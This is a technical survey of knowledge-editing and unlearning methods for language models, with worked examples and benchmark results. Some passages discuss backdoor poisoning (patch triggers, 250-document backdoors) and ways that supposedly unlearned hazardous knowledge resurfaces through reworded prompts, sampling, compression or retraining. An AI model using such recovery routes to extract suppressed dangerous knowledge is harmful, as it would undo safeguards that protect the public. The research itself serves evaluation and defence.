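A small example shows what C does. Suppose keys and values have two numbers each, and W returns every key unchanged. The sample of ordinary text contains the key (1, 0) nine times and the key (0, 1) once, so C has 9 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The edit should make the key (1, 1) return (1, 3). Then r = (0, 2), C⁻¹k* = (1/9, 1) and k*ᵀC⁻¹k* = 10/9. The edit adds 0.2 and 1.8 to the second row of W and leaves the first row unchanged.

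| Key | Value before | After ROME | After the same edit without C |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1), the edited fact | (1, 1) | (1, 3) | (1, 3) |
| (1, 0), common in the text | (1, 0) | (1, 0.2) | (1, 1) |
| (0, 1), rare in the text | (0, 1) | (0, 2.8) | (0, 2) |

Both edits give the new value exactly. ROME changes the value for the common key only slightly, and most of the damage is to the value for the rare key. A developer who edits a model this way should therefore test obscure facts as well as famous ones.

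A ROME edit, like training on "A is B", works in only one direction. A question about landmarks in Seattle uses a different key from one about the Space Needle, so changing both answers takes two edits.

### MEMIT and AlphaEdit

MEMIT, the same group's successor to ROME, edits many facts at once and spreads the change over several layers. It trades accuracy on the new facts against disturbance to the old ones. If K₁ and V₁ hold the new keys and values and K₀ holds keys from ordinary text, it minimises

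‖(W + Δ)K₁ − V₁‖² + λ‖ΔK₀‖²

With R = V₁ − WK₁ and C₀ = K₀K₀ᵀ, the solution that Gupta and colleagues give is

Δ = RK₁ᵀ(λC₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹

In the two-number example, λ = 1 would raise the second number of the edited value from 1 to only 2.05, and λ = 0.1 would raise it to 2.83. As λ approaches zero, the result approaches ROME's. Computing C₀ is the upfront work discussed earlier.

Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, wanted old facts to keep their values exactly. They multiply the change by a projection matrix P, which removes every direction that the keys in K₀ use. This makes ΔPK₀ = 0, and so

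(W + ΔP)K₀ = WK₀

If the text in the example had contained only the key (1, 0), the projection would allow changes only in the second direction. Without a penalty on the size of the change, the edit would add 2 to the bottom-right entry of W. The key (1, 1) would then return (1, 3), and (1, 0) would still return (1, 0).

If both keys appear in the text, however, no direction is free and AlphaEdit can't make the edit. Real keys have thousands of dimensions, but ordinary text uses nearly all of them at least slightly. Fang and colleagues estimate K₀ from a sample of 100,000 Wikipedia facts, and they therefore count a direction as free if the sample uses it very little, meaning that its eigenvalue in K₀K₀ᵀ is at most 0.01. The guarantee is thus approximate and covers only keys like those in the sample.

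### Earlier editors and the usual scores

Researchers had tried other ways to edit facts before ROME. KnowledgeEditor and MEND, both from 2021, train a second network to predict the weight change for each new fact. MEND's network does this by transforming the ordinary fine-tuning gradient. The knowledge-neurons method uses gradients to find individual neurons associated with a fact, then changes the weights attached to them.

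Meng and colleagues compared these methods on CounterFact, their set of planted falsehoods, such as that the physicist Pierre Curie worked in medicine. They used three scores that have since become standard:

- Success is the share of edits after which the new answer is more probable than the old one on the prompt used for the edit.
- Rewording applies the same test to paraphrases of that prompt.
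- Locality is the share of prompts about similar subjects on which the old answer, which is correct for them, stays more probable than the new one.

These are the results for single edits to GPT-2 XL:

| Editor | Success | Rewording | Locality |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100.0% | 87.9% | 40.4% |
| The same, with a limit on each weight | 99.1% | 48.7% | 70.3% |
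| Knowledge neurons | 28.7% | 28.0% | 72.9% |
| KnowledgeEditor | 84.3% | 75.4% | 30.9% |
| MEND | 99.1% | 65.4% | 37.9% |
| ROME | 100.0% | 96.4% | 75.4% |

The other editing methods either failed on paraphrases or changed facts they should have left alone. After MEND changed Curie's field to medicine, the model also placed the physicist Robert Millikan in medicine. Training MEND on CounterFact raised its paraphrase score to 97.0 percent but cut its locality score to 5.5 percent. ROME did well on both measures, though 15 volunteers found its text somewhat less fluent than text from the weight-limited fine-tuning.

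All three scores compare only the new answer and the old one. An edit succeeds if it gives the new answer any positive margin over the old one. The model could still assign a higher probability to a third answer, or write nonsense.

### Letting edited models answer freely

In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested edited models by letting them write their own answers. They collected 19,249 questions from three public question-answering datasets and edited each model only on the questions it had answered wrongly. The researchers did not plant these mistakes, although many were probably gaps in knowledge rather than learned errors. Six editing methods corrected Llama 2 7B on an average of 38.5 percent of the questions, compared with about 96 percent in earlier studies.

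The results for Llama 3 8B, with each edit made separately to the original model, were similar:

| Editor | Usual success test | Free answer | Free answer, reworded question |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 98.7% | 69.1% | 57.0% |
| MEMIT | 96.7% | 64.9% | 56.6% |
| Fine-tuning | 100.0% | 56.0% | 57.6% |
| WISE | 91.0% | 12.1% | 13.8% |
| GRACE | 99.9% | 1.8% | 10.3% |

WISE and GRACE store edits in added memory modules and leave the original weights alone.

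Much of the difference comes from teacher forcing, in which the tester gives the model the correct answer up to each token and has it predict only the next one. One question in the set is whom Grete Stern married, and the answer is Horacio Coppola. Under teacher forcing, a model that would have begun with the wrong first name is still given "Horacio" before it predicts "Coppola". Earlier tests also ignored anything the model wrote beyond the length of the correct answer, and gave partial credit for matching tokens. Yang and colleagues let the model write until it stopped, then had another language model judge the whole answer.

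WISE and GRACE did so badly mainly because their edited models gave the right answer and then added false statements. A more lenient judge might have accepted some of these answers, but a user would still have read the false statements.

Whether an edit works can also depend on the text around the question. With teacher forcing still in place, adding ordinary context such as task instructions cut GRACE's success rate on Llama 3 from 99.8 to 41.2 percent, while ROME's fell only from 98.5 to 93.0 percent.

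### Whether consequences follow

Two benchmarks from 2023 test whether editing a fact also changes the answers that depend on it. RippleEdits covers related facts. For instance, if an edit gives a footballer a new club, the league he plays in may have to change too. The editing methods tested on RippleEdits did not change related facts consistently, and putting the new fact in the prompt worked better. MQuAKE uses questions that take several steps to answer, such as whom Britain's prime minister is married to after an edit changes who the prime minister is.

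Jung, Son and Lim (2026), in *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization*, used a corrected version of MQuAKE, MQuAKE-Remastered. They applied its edits one after another to Llama 3.1 8B and tested the model at the end:

| Editor | Free answer | Reworded question | Multiple choice | Several steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | 1.4% | 1.4% | 0.0% | 2.0% |
| WISE | 19.3% | 14.7% | 0.0% | 2.8% |
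| AlphaEdit | 60.4% | 51.4% | 43.4% | 7.9% |
| GLIME | 83.0% | 80.0% | 63.3% | 18.4% |

GLIME, the paper's own method, is closer to fine-tuning than to ROME. It trains the feed-forward networks of five layers on each new answer. To limit the damage, it also trains on general preference pairs unrelated to the edits, replays a few earlier edits at each step, and removes from each gradient the directions that earlier edits used.

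The long series of edits had ruined the MEMIT model, so we can infer little from its row about whether a single MEMIT edit has the right consequences. The AlphaEdit result is more informative. If each step of a four-step question succeeded 60 percent of the time, independently of the others, the model would get about 13 percent of such questions right. AlphaEdit scored 7.9 percent, so poor recall alone probably doesn't explain its failures.

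### Thousands of edits in a row

Facts keep changing, so developers want to edit the same model repeatedly. Fang and colleagues made 2,000 CounterFact edits to Llama 3 8B in 20 batches. Afterwards, AlphaEdit had a success score of 98.9 percent, compared with 65.7 percent for MEMIT. MEMIT scored 98.6 percent on the older GPT-J, so how quickly an editor fails depends on the model. Locality on Llama 3 fell from 89.5 percent before editing to 67.9 percent after AlphaEdit, so the method's protection of stored keys did not extend to many facts about similar subjects.

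Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, obtained almost the same three scores and then kept editing. After 5,000 edits, success was between 48 and 49 percent in all four models they tested, close to the 50 percent expected from ranking the two answers at random. By 10,000 edits, Llama 3 8B's score on a test of general knowledge had dropped from about 0.6 to about 0.1. GPT-J's success score was back up to 97.8 percent, but the researchers couldn't tell whether the model had recovered or the measurement was wrong.

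They also found that AlphaEdit doesn't work on every model. After 2,000 edits it reached 99.8 percent on Qwen2.5-3B but only 48.9 percent on Phi-3 and 45.3 percent on Gemma-2. They suspect Gemma-2 is difficult because it rescales the output of each feed-forward network before adding it to the running representation, which the formula doesn't account for.

Most worryingly, the edited models wrote incoherent text even after 2,000 edits, when their success scores matched the original paper's. A bug in the released code for generating text seemed to explain similar incoherence in the unedited models, but fixing it did not help the edited ones. The editing may have damaged them, or the code may contain another bug.

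Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit*, explain why repeated editing fails when a single large batch does not. On Llama 3 8B, MEMIT and AlphaEdit both broke down after about 2,000 edits made one at a time, but batch editing still worked with 10,000. The usual update for edit number t is

W_t = W_(t−1) + r_t k_tᵀA_t⁻¹

A_t is the sum of kkᵀ over keys from ordinary text and, in the better methods, over all edits so far. The researchers derived an update that gives the same result as editing everything in one batch. With equal weight on old and new facts, it rearranges to

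W_t = W_(t−1) + [r_t − (W_(t−1) − W₀)k_t] k_tᵀA_t⁻¹

W₀ is the original matrix, and r_t is the shift the edit needs relative to the original model. The extra term subtracts any shift earlier edits have already caused for this key.

Suppose every key is just the number 1, ordinary text contributes 1 to A, and 1,000 similar edits each need the same shift of 1. The right total change is then about 1, but the three kinds of update give very different totals:

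| Update | Total change after 1,000 edits |
|---|---|
| Leaves earlier edits out of A_t | 500 |
| Includes earlier edits in A_t | 6.5 |
| Also subtracts earlier shifts | 0.999 |

Liu and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, the change to the weights grows in proportion to the number of edits under the first update, grows with the logarithm of that number under the second, and stays below a fixed limit under the third. Methods that shrink or trim each change afterwards delayed the collapse by only a few hundred edits.

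With the third update, MEMIT's success rate on Qwen3-8B was 98.8 percent after 1,000 CounterFact edits and 91.3 percent after 10,000. The model's general knowledge score fell only from 72.5 to 70.5 percent. But the edits, though more stable, did not generalize well. Even after the first 1,000, the model gave the new answer to only 54.4 percent of reworded prompts. The equivalence to batch editing is also not exact in standard MEMIT, because edits to one layer alter the keys in later layers.

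Making many edits to one subject causes a separate problem. ROME's key depends on the subject, so several facts about the same person share almost the same key. *Beyond the Covariance Trap* (2026) proposes an editor for this case, but the editor's overall score on Llama 3.1 8B fell from 67.3 percent after 20 successive edits to 59.2 percent after 40.

### A model trained only on invented facts

Editing methods are hard to compare fairly on ordinary models because nobody knows everything those models have learned. In *Behemoth*, Iofinova and Alistarh (2026) trained a small model from scratch on invented facts alone. The main version had 120,000 subjects with six facts each, written in made-up tokens. The 31-million-weight model learned about 95 percent of the facts, and the researchers then changed some of them. Because the model learned the original facts during its main training, replacing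 them resembles correcting an error from pretraining, except that none of the facts is true or false.

For a single change, LoRA with rank 32 succeeded and left the rest of the model's knowledge largely intact, while ROME failed about 5 percent of the time. LoRA had more data than ROME, since its training set repeated the new fact 250 times and included facts that should stay the same. Making ten changes at once with LoRA required a rank of at least 64, and higher ranks did more damage to other facts. The researchers tested ROME only on single changes.

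Two further versions of the data tested whether editing one fact also changed the facts that depend on it. In one, the first fact about each subject completely determined the second. ROME changed the first fact every time but the second only 90 percent of the time. The other version had facts of the form "Mary works at Acme", "Acme is in Springfield" and "Mary lives in Springfield". Changing a person's employer almost never changed the model's answer about where that person lived, with any method tested.

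The second result probably has more to do with the model than with the editors. The model could learn only about 80,000 subjects with these linked facts, instead of 120,000, which suggests that it had memorised where each person lived rather than deriving it from the employer. If so, changing a person's employer would not update where the model places their home. Language models may also memorise many linked facts independently when they learn from the web, where both facts often appear in print. A developer may therefore have to correct each important consequence separately.

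### Does finding a fact show where to edit it?

The ROME paper presents the method's success as evidence about where models store facts. Edits worked best in the middle layers, at the last token of the subject's name, the same location that causal tracing had identified.

In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) compared tracing results with the success of edits at different layers. They found that tracing was almost no help in choosing the best layer for changing a given fact. Editing often worked well in layers where tracing had found little sign of the fact.

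Every layer adds its output to the same running representation, so a large enough addition in one layer can outweigh an answer that comes from another. A successful edit shows that the edited layer can supply the new answer, but it doesn't prove that the layer supplied the old one.

Behemoth partly supports both sides. In its small model, tracing pointed to the first feed-forward network at the subject's position, and ROME worked best there. Fine-tuning could make a single change in any layer. For ten changes, it preserved the most other knowledge when it trained the first or last feed-forward network, or the last attention layer. Tracing did not identify those final layers as useful. Tracing may therefore be a reasonable guide for ROME, which relies on the same account of how models recall facts, but a poor one for other methods. A developer can instead try several layers and keep the one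 that scores best on held-out questions.

### Which other beliefs should change

Even a perfect editing method would need a standard for which other claims to change when it corrects one. Hase, Hofweber and colleagues argue in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* (2024) that researchers have not properly defined this standard. One candidate they consider is an idealised Bayesian reasoner, which adjusts the probability of every related claim when it learns something new.

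Suppose a model gives a 70 percent probability that Mary works at Acme, and a developer corrects its answer about where she lives to Shelbyville, a distant town. If 5 percent of Acme's staff live in Shelbyville, and Mary would have a 50 percent chance of living there if she worked elsewhere, Bayes' rule gives

P(Acme | Shelbyville) = (0.7 × 0.05) / (0.7 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.5) = 0.19

The model should now assign a lower probability to Mary working at Acme. But ROME and its successors are designed to keep all other answers the same, and this rational change would count as damage in a locality test that included Mary's employer.

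Edits that plant a falsehood are the hardest to evaluate. If Pierre Curie had worked in medicine, nobody can say whether he would still have studied radiation with Marie Curie, so a benchmark has to decide somewhat arbitrarily which answers count as right. Corrections are easier to judge because the consequences of a truth are also true, and a developer can look them up. The difficulty is finding out which of the model's other answers were wrong for the same reason.

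It is also unclear in what sense a model has beliefs to revise. A model learns to write in many voices, and a corrected model should still be able to write dialogue for a grandmother who warns that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis. A test that only counts how often the old claim appears would score that dialogue as a failed correction.

### When editing makes sense

Meng and colleagues built ROME to study how models store knowledge, and it is still useful for that, but they did not intend it for large-scale correction. For correcting errors, editing suits a small number of short facts, such as the name of a new office-holder, in a model whose design the editing method supports. When ROME was used to correct mistakes that Llama 3 had made by itself, the model gave more correct free-form answers to the questions used for the edits than it did after basic fine-tuning. Editing is poorly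 suited to claims that need a paragraph of explanation, as AlphaEdit's weak results compared with training on synthetic documents showed.

When facts change every week, retrieval looks safer than editing the weights, just as it looks safer than fine-tuning. *Towards Scalable Lifelong Knowledge Editing with Selective Knowledge Suppression* (Jung, Lee and Lim, 2026) proposes a system that retrieves the relevant correction for each question and lowers the probability of the model's old answer as the model writes.

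A developer who edits the weights should keep the original model and a list of every correction. When new corrections arrive, the developer can apply the whole list to the original weights in a single batch, which avoids the accumulated damage that destroys models after many separate edits. If the edited model gives worse free-form answers to reworded and related questions than before, the developer can go back to the original model.

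## Unlearning the false material

Unlearning is meant to make a trained model behave as if it had never seen certain data. Researchers developed it mainly for private records, copyrighted books and dangerous knowledge, where the developer only wants the model to stop giving an answer. A developer correcting a learned error also needs the model to give the right answer, which removal alone doesn't ensure. Most current methods also leave much of the target information in the weights.

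### What a perfect result would look like

Researchers call the text a model should unlearn the "forget set" and the rest of its training data the "retain set." The ideal result is the model that the same training procedure would have produced from the retain set alone. A developer could get that model by repeating pretraining on the retain set, but unlearning methods try to approximate it with less compute by adjusting the trained model. Filtering out the text would avoid the problem, as would confining what the model learns from it to removable modules, which Anthropic has tried for knowledge with both good and harmful uses. However, a developer has to do either before the model learns the material.

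Even the ideal model may not give the correct answer. Suppose a model completes "The capital of Australia is" with Sydney 90 percent of the time, Melbourne 6 percent, Canberra 3 percent and something else 1 percent. If a developer removes Sydney and the other answers share its probability in proportion to their own, Melbourne gets 60 percent and Canberra 30, so the most likely answer is still wrong. A retain set with many sentences about Canberra would give a better result, but the correct answer would then come from those sentences, and the removal would only eliminate Sydney.

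Something similar happened when Anthropic researchers interfered with the neurons that help a model recall who wrote *One Hundred Years of Solitude*. According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (iFeng, 2026), the model then named Borges instead of Gabriel García Márquez. Borges is another famous Latin American writer, so he fitted the remaining clues.

Removing false material makes more sense when there is no truth to replace it with. A model that had never read the phrase "vegetative electron microscopy" would be very unlikely to put it in a scientific paper. But if a user asked what the phrase meant, that model might well invent a meaning. It would need corrective data to explain that the phrase probably came from a scanning mistake.

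### When some of the bad data is still missing

Unlearning research usually assumes that the developer can list everything in the forget set. That is realistic when a person asks a company to delete their records, but not when a myth is spread over thousands of web pages. Goel, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, define a version of the problem for data that is wrong, where the developer has found only a fraction

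α = identified bad examples / all bad examples

The goal is to make the model answer correctly on every input that the bad examples affected, including inputs affected by examples nobody has found. Retraining without the known bad data is no longer the ideal, because the undiscovered bad examples are still in the retain set and the model learns the same fault from them again. The task therefore gets harder as α falls, as *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* (2026) also notes.

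Goel and colleagues planted two kinds of fault in image classifiers. In the first, they added a small white patch to some training images and relabelled them all as one class, which made the patch a trigger for that class. In the second, they swapped the labels on half the images of two similar classes, such as cats and dogs. They gave each unlearning method between 10 and 100 percent of the bad images.

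Retraining did not remove the fault even when the researchers knew 80 percent of the bad examples and only 1 percent of the training set was bad. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection with 50,000 training images, 1 percent is 500 images, so 100 bad images, or 0.2 percent of the set, would remain. The researchers saw similar trends when they poisoned only 0.2 percent to begin with, so the remaining images could plausibly cause the fault by themselves. Souly and colleagues' finding that 250 documents can plant a backdoor in a language model of any tested size supports this explanation.

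Selective Synaptic Dampening did much better on the first fault. It estimates how much each weight matters to the bad examples and to the training data as a whole, then shrinks the weights that matter far more to the bad ones. Given only 10 percent of the poisoned images, it removed the effect of the white patch but also cut overall accuracy significantly. It failed completely on the swapped labels. A model may recognise an artificial patch with weights used for little else, whereas a confusion between cats and dogs probably involves the same weights as everything the model correctly knows about them.

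Most learned errors in language models are more like the swapped labels. The arthritis myth, for example, is closely connected to true knowledge of joints, and the pages that repeat it aren't marked. A developer can use the known bad pages to search for others, which is easy for a fixed phrase but much harder for a claim that people word in many ways. But the developer usually knows the right answer and can teach it to the model without finding any of the bad pages.

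### Pushing the false answer down

The oldest approach runs training backwards. Ordinary training lowers the loss on a text, so gradient ascent raises it on the forget set. On its own this quickly damages other abilities, and developers usually add ordinary training on the retain set:

L = −L_forget + λL_retain

To see what the first term does, take a false answer f with probability p_f. The slopes derived earlier for a single training step now have the opposite sign:

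- the false answer's score falls by η(1 − p_f)
- every other answer's score rises by η times its own probability

In the Sydney example, the second line means that each step raises Melbourne's score twice as much as Canberra's. Ascent gives the largest increase to whichever answer was already the next most probable, whether or not it is true.

Gradient ascent damages the model because its updates grow stronger as the false answer becomes less likely. They scale with 1 − p_f, which is 0.1 when the model gives the false answer 90 percent of the time and 0.999 when it gives it 0.1 percent of the time. In ordinary training, the corresponding factor, 1 − p_t, shrinks as the target answer becomes more likely, so the updates weaken. The ascent loss also has no minimum, since log p_f can fall without limit. If the developer doesn't stop in time, training keeps changing the weights at nearly full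 strength to suppress an answer the model already rarely gives.

Negative preference optimization (NPO), a 2024 method, slows this down. Its loss is

L_NPO = −(2/β) log σ(−β log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)))

where y is the answer to forget, π the model in training, π_ref a frozen copy from before unlearning, and σ the same function as in direct preference optimization (DPO). Apart from a constant factor, this is the DPO loss without a preferred answer. Its gradient is the gradient-ascent gradient multiplied by

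w = 2r^β / (1 + r^β), where r = π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)

At the start, r and w are both 1, so the two methods take the same first step. As the answer becomes less likely, r and w both shrink towards zero.

A small calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose the false answer's probability, p_f, starts at 90 percent, and each step of ascent lowers its log-odds, log(p_f/(1 − p_f)), by 0.1(1 − p_f). NPO multiplies that step by w, with β = 0.1. A true answer to a related question starts at 95 percent and depends on some of the same weights, so whenever the false answer's log-odds fall, the true answer's fall by 5 percent as much. There is no retain term.

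| Steps | False answer's log-odds, ascent | Related truth, ascent | False answer's log-odds, NPO | Related truth, NPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.2 | 95% | 2.2 | 95% |
| 200 | −8.7 | 92% | −7.0 | 92% |
| 1,000 | −88.7 | 17% | −27.8 | 81% |
| 10,000 | −988.7 | about 0% | −52.8 | 55% |

After 200 steps, both gradient ascent and NPO have cut the probability of the false answer to less than 0.1 percent with little damage. Further training is wasted, but neither method stops by itself. Under ascent, the log-odds of the false answer keep falling linearly with the number of steps, and the model loses the related truth too. Under NPO, they fall roughly with the logarithm of the number of steps, so a developer has much longer to notice the damage.

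A retain term would help here if the retain set contained the related question. With λ = 1, it would balance the spillover from ascent when the true answer had a probability of about 95 percent. It would not directly protect facts with no example in the retain set.

Real models behave much like this. *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (2025) compared gradient ascent and NPO on Llama 3.1 8B and shows examples in which gradient ascent made the whole model collapse. With NPO, the model still gave the supposedly forgotten answer in other words, as one would expect from a loss that penalises particular strings of text. For example, a model that has unlearned "cracking your knuckles causes arthritis" may still warn that the habit wears out the joints. NPO does not reliably prevent damage either. *Probing knowledge recovery in unlearned models* found that models unlearned with NPO, or with gradient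 ascent and a retain term, had degenerated too far to measure properly.

Unlearning can accidentally remove harmless knowledge. *Probing Hidden Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs* (Ko, Just and colleagues, 2025) used generated test questions to look for such losses. In the worst case, 98.7 percent of the questions got irrelevant or nonsensical answers, although the original model could answer them. Standard benchmarks had missed these losses. Because the questions came from a search for weak spots, the model would do far better on typical questions, but a developer who checks only a general exam could miss lost knowledge closely related to the corrected fact.

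### Disrupting the internal activity

Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), also from 2024, acts on the model's internal activity instead of its answers. As *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow* describes it, the developer fine-tunes the model on a forget set of hazardous knowledge and a retain set of knowledge to keep. The loss has one term for each:

L = ‖h(x_f) − c·u‖² + λ‖h(x_r) − h₀(x_r)‖²

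Here h(x) is the activity at one chosen layer as the model processes text x, and h₀(x) is the same activity in the original model. The loss averages over the tokens. The vector u has a fixed random direction, and c sets its length. The first term pulls the activity on forget text x_f towards this meaningless vector, so the later layers receive little usable information. The second term keeps the activity on retain text x_r close to that of the original model. Neither term can fall below zero, so RMU has a natural end point, unlike gradient ascent.

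This design suits removing an entire subject better than removing a false claim. "Cracking your knuckles causes arthritis" and "Cracking your knuckles does not cause arthritis" share nearly all their words, and a model probably represents them in similar ways until it reaches the words that differ. Training that scrambles the model's activity on one sentence is likely to scramble it on the other, leaving the model unable to discuss the question. Putting the true sentence in the retain set would make the two terms conflict.

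### Whether the information is gone

Two tests dominate this research. TOFU (Task of Fictitious Unlearning) consists of 20 questions and answers about each of 200 invented authors. Researchers fine-tune a model on all 4,000 answers, then try to make it forget 1, 5 or 10 percent of the authors. Because the authors are invented, any model that hasn't been trained on the data knows nothing about them and can serve as a clean comparison. WMDP is a set of multiple-choice questions that stand in for dangerous knowledge about biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Models learn this material in pretraining, so WMDP is closer to the situation of a developer trying to correct an error a model has already learned.

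Unlearning methods tested on WMDP usually aim for low accuracy on that benchmark without changing accuracy on MMLU, a broad exam in many subjects. *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* (2026) adds two stricter measures: the highest accuracy reached in several recovery attempts, and accuracy on a generated list of boundary questions, which tests how much knowledge the model has kept.

A low score on either test could mean that the information is gone or that the model no longer produces it when asked. In 2024, Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger tried to distinguish the two by testing whether a model could regain supposedly forgotten facts from its pretraining. They chose facts that the model could not infer from anything they supplied. It regained 88 percent of its accuracy from before unlearning, according to the abstract listed by MATS, an AI safety research fellowship. They later updated some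 results, and *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights* reports that the conclusion of their stress tests stayed the same.

They also found that unlearning seemed more robust when the model had learned the facts in an extra round of fine-tuning than in pretraining. Tests with planted facts, such as TOFU, may therefore overstate how well unlearning works on errors that a model learned in pretraining.

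Even on planted facts, the results are poor. *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues, 2026), by eight researchers at Microsoft and the University of Massachusetts, compared six methods on TOFU using Llama 3.2 3B, a small Meta model. Microsoft Research summarised the work in November 2026 as *Forgotten, or just hidden?* Two of the methods change only the model's input and leave its weights alone. They did badly on the standard measures, so the researchers ran the harder test on the other four. They took the 40 questions about two authors the model was meant to forget and used strategically worded prompts to try to get the answers back.

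| Method | Forget quality | Answers that revealed forgotten information |
|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | n/a | 87.5% |
| NPO | 0.919 | 72.8% |
| SimNPO, a version of NPO without the frozen copy | 0.999 | 74.7% |
| AltPO, which also trains in alternative answers | 0.919 | 75.3% |
| RMU | 0.765 | 84.3% |

Forget quality is the p-value of a statistical test that compares a model's behaviour on the forgotten questions with that of a model trained only on the retain set. A high score means only that the test found no clear difference, and a test on 40 questions can easily miss one. The two input-based methods scored 0.27 and 0.41 with two forgotten authors, but below 0.01 with twenty. Part of that drop may be due to the size of the test, because the same difference in behaviour gives a smaller p-value when there are ten times as many questions.

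The recovery rates have weaknesses too. An AI judge rated from 0 to 1 how much of the reference answer each response revealed, and the researchers counted any score above 0.2 as a leak. A person checked ten responses and found the judge wrong on three. It had counted two plausible but incorrect answers as leaks and missed one real leak. Some correct answers may also have been guesses, such as that an author called Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti was born in Kuwait City. Running the same prompts on a model never trained on the authors would show how often such guesses succeed. Still, the small gap in recovery rates between the four methods and no unlearning is hard to explain unless much of the information survived.

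By contrast, when Gupta and colleagues translated the 40 questions into seven languages and asked them in the ordinary way, only 2.95 percent of the answers leaked anything. They measured leaks by word overlap with the reference answer, which works poorly across alphabets and may be why Arabic, Hindi and Japanese all scored zero. The highest rate, in German, was still only 10 percent.

In Anthropic's *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined the internals of publicly released models to which other researchers had applied unlearning methods targeting WMDP's cybersecurity questions. They conclude that most of the methods they tested appear to hide the knowledge rather than remove it. The models had learned this material in pretraining, not from data planted for the test.

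The researchers' main comparison, as iFeng reports it, scored the same 1,987 questions in two ways. In the usual method, a model picks a letter from A to D, and some of the unlearned models got close to 25 percent right, the rate expected from guessing. The second method left out the letters and compared the probabilities each model gave to the four written answers. By this method, 14 of the 23 unlearned models still ranked the right answer first on most of the questions they had got right before unlearning. A few of those answers may be easy to pick from their wording alone, as in TruthfulQA, but chance would put the right answer first only a quarter of the time.

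The study also suggests how the methods hide knowledge that remains in the model. In some models, text about cybersecurity seems to act as a trigger that disrupts the processing of whatever follows. In others, including those unlearned with gradient ascent and NPO, the right answer still seems to form in the middle layers before the last layers suppress it. This fits the losses above, which reward a model for making the answer less probable but not for removing the steps that lead to it.

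Feng, Xu and colleagues show in *Existing Large Language Model unlearning evaluations are inconclusive* that some recovery tests give the model substantial new information, so the model may be relearning the material rather than remembering it. They also found that results vary widely between tasks. Deeb and Roger designed their test to avoid the first problem, and the comparison of written answers also avoids it because it involves no further training.

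### Errors that nobody tries to recover

Hidden knowledge is a serious problem when it could help someone build a weapon, but hardly anyone will try hard to make a chatbot repeat an ordinary mistake, such as a myth about knuckles. For mistakes like this, a developer may only need suppression that holds up in everyday use, and the low leak rate on plainly translated questions is mildly encouraging. However, a suppressed error can return even when nobody is trying to bring it back.

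One route is ordinary sampling. Many tests have the model choose the most probable token every time, while chatbots usually choose with some randomness. *Leak@k*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, found that with almost all existing methods, forgotten information reliably resurfaces under this kind of sampling. If each answer has a probability q of containing the old error, the chance of seeing it at least once in k answers is

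1 − (1 − q)^k

With q = 0.02, a test that always takes the most probable answer would probably never show the error. A tester who sampled 50 answers would have a 64 percent chance of seeing it, and 10,000 users who asked the question would get about 200 false answers. That may be tolerable for a harmless myth, but it isn't for a drug dose.

Compressing a model can also bring back unlearned material. Companies often store a model's weights with fewer digits so that it runs on cheaper hardware. *Reversing unlearning with compression techniques* cites a 2024 study in which this step restored a substantial part of the supposedly forgotten knowledge. Unlearning tends to make small changes to the weights, and rounding can erase them. A developer should therefore test both the original model and the compressed version that users will get.

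Unlearned material probably returns most often through later training, since developers keep fine-tuning their models. *Bitter Lessons from Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* explains why a small amount of training can undo unlearning. Most methods suppress a behaviour without changing the weights much, so the structure behind it stays in place. When later training rewards anything related, reconnecting that structure takes a smaller change than building a new one. The experiments behind this explanation used training meant to restore an ability, and fine-tuning on customer service chats would presumably restore less. New web text is riskier because it may well repeat the myth, and a model that still stores the myth will probably relearn it faster than a model that never stored it would learn it.

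### Starting again with fresh weights

If the old structure is the problem, a developer can leave it behind. In distillation, one model (the student) learns to imitate the predictions of another (the teacher). After unlearning, the developer makes the suppressed model the teacher, gives the student new random weights, and trains it on general text to minimise

L = KL(p_teacher ‖ p_student)

The student learns from the teacher's outputs and doesn't receive the teacher's weights, so it has no direct way to acquire any of the teacher's knowledge that never appears in those outputs.

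*Bitter Lessons* tested both halves of this argument on small models pretrained from scratch. It first trained a model with an unwanted ability to match the outputs of one that had never seen the material. This is the best that suppression can do, yet a little further training quickly restored the ability. Student models that started from fresh weights were much more resistant to relearning it. The experiments dealt with whole abilities, not single false claims, so it is unknown how well the method works on a learned error.

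Distilling into a student the same size as the teacher takes about a third more compute than ordinary pretraining on the same text, because the teacher has to make a prediction for every token the student reads. Repeating all 15 trillion tokens of Llama 3.1 8B's pretraining this way would take about 500,000 times as much compute as the 40-million-token correction discussed earlier. A student can often learn from fewer tokens, because the teacher's full list of probabilities carries more information than a single next token. The team also tried a version that takes less compute, in which the student starts as a copy of the teacher with noise mixed into its weights. Adding more noise removes more of the old structure but leaves the student with more to relearn.

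No developer would distil a model just to correct one error, such as a wrong oven temperature. But companies often distil a large model (the teacher) into a smaller one (the student) anyway, and then the only extra work is correcting the teacher first. The correction has to be thorough, because the student learns the teacher's probabilities as well as its preferred answers. If the teacher still gives the false answer 5 percent of the time, training pushes the student towards the same rate.

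### Putting the truth in its place

Unlearning can also replace an answer instead of leaving a gap. AltPO, one of the four methods in the Microsoft study, penalises the forgotten answer and rewards a plausible alternative, which reduces the nonsense that pure suppression can produce. Its recovery rate of 75.3 percent was slightly worse than NPO's, so the alternative answers did not make the old ones harder to recover. But the study used invented authors, who had no true biographies that the method could teach instead. A few substitute answers per question also give a model far less to learn from than thousands of synthetic documents on one claim, which is the overwriting method with the best evidence so far.

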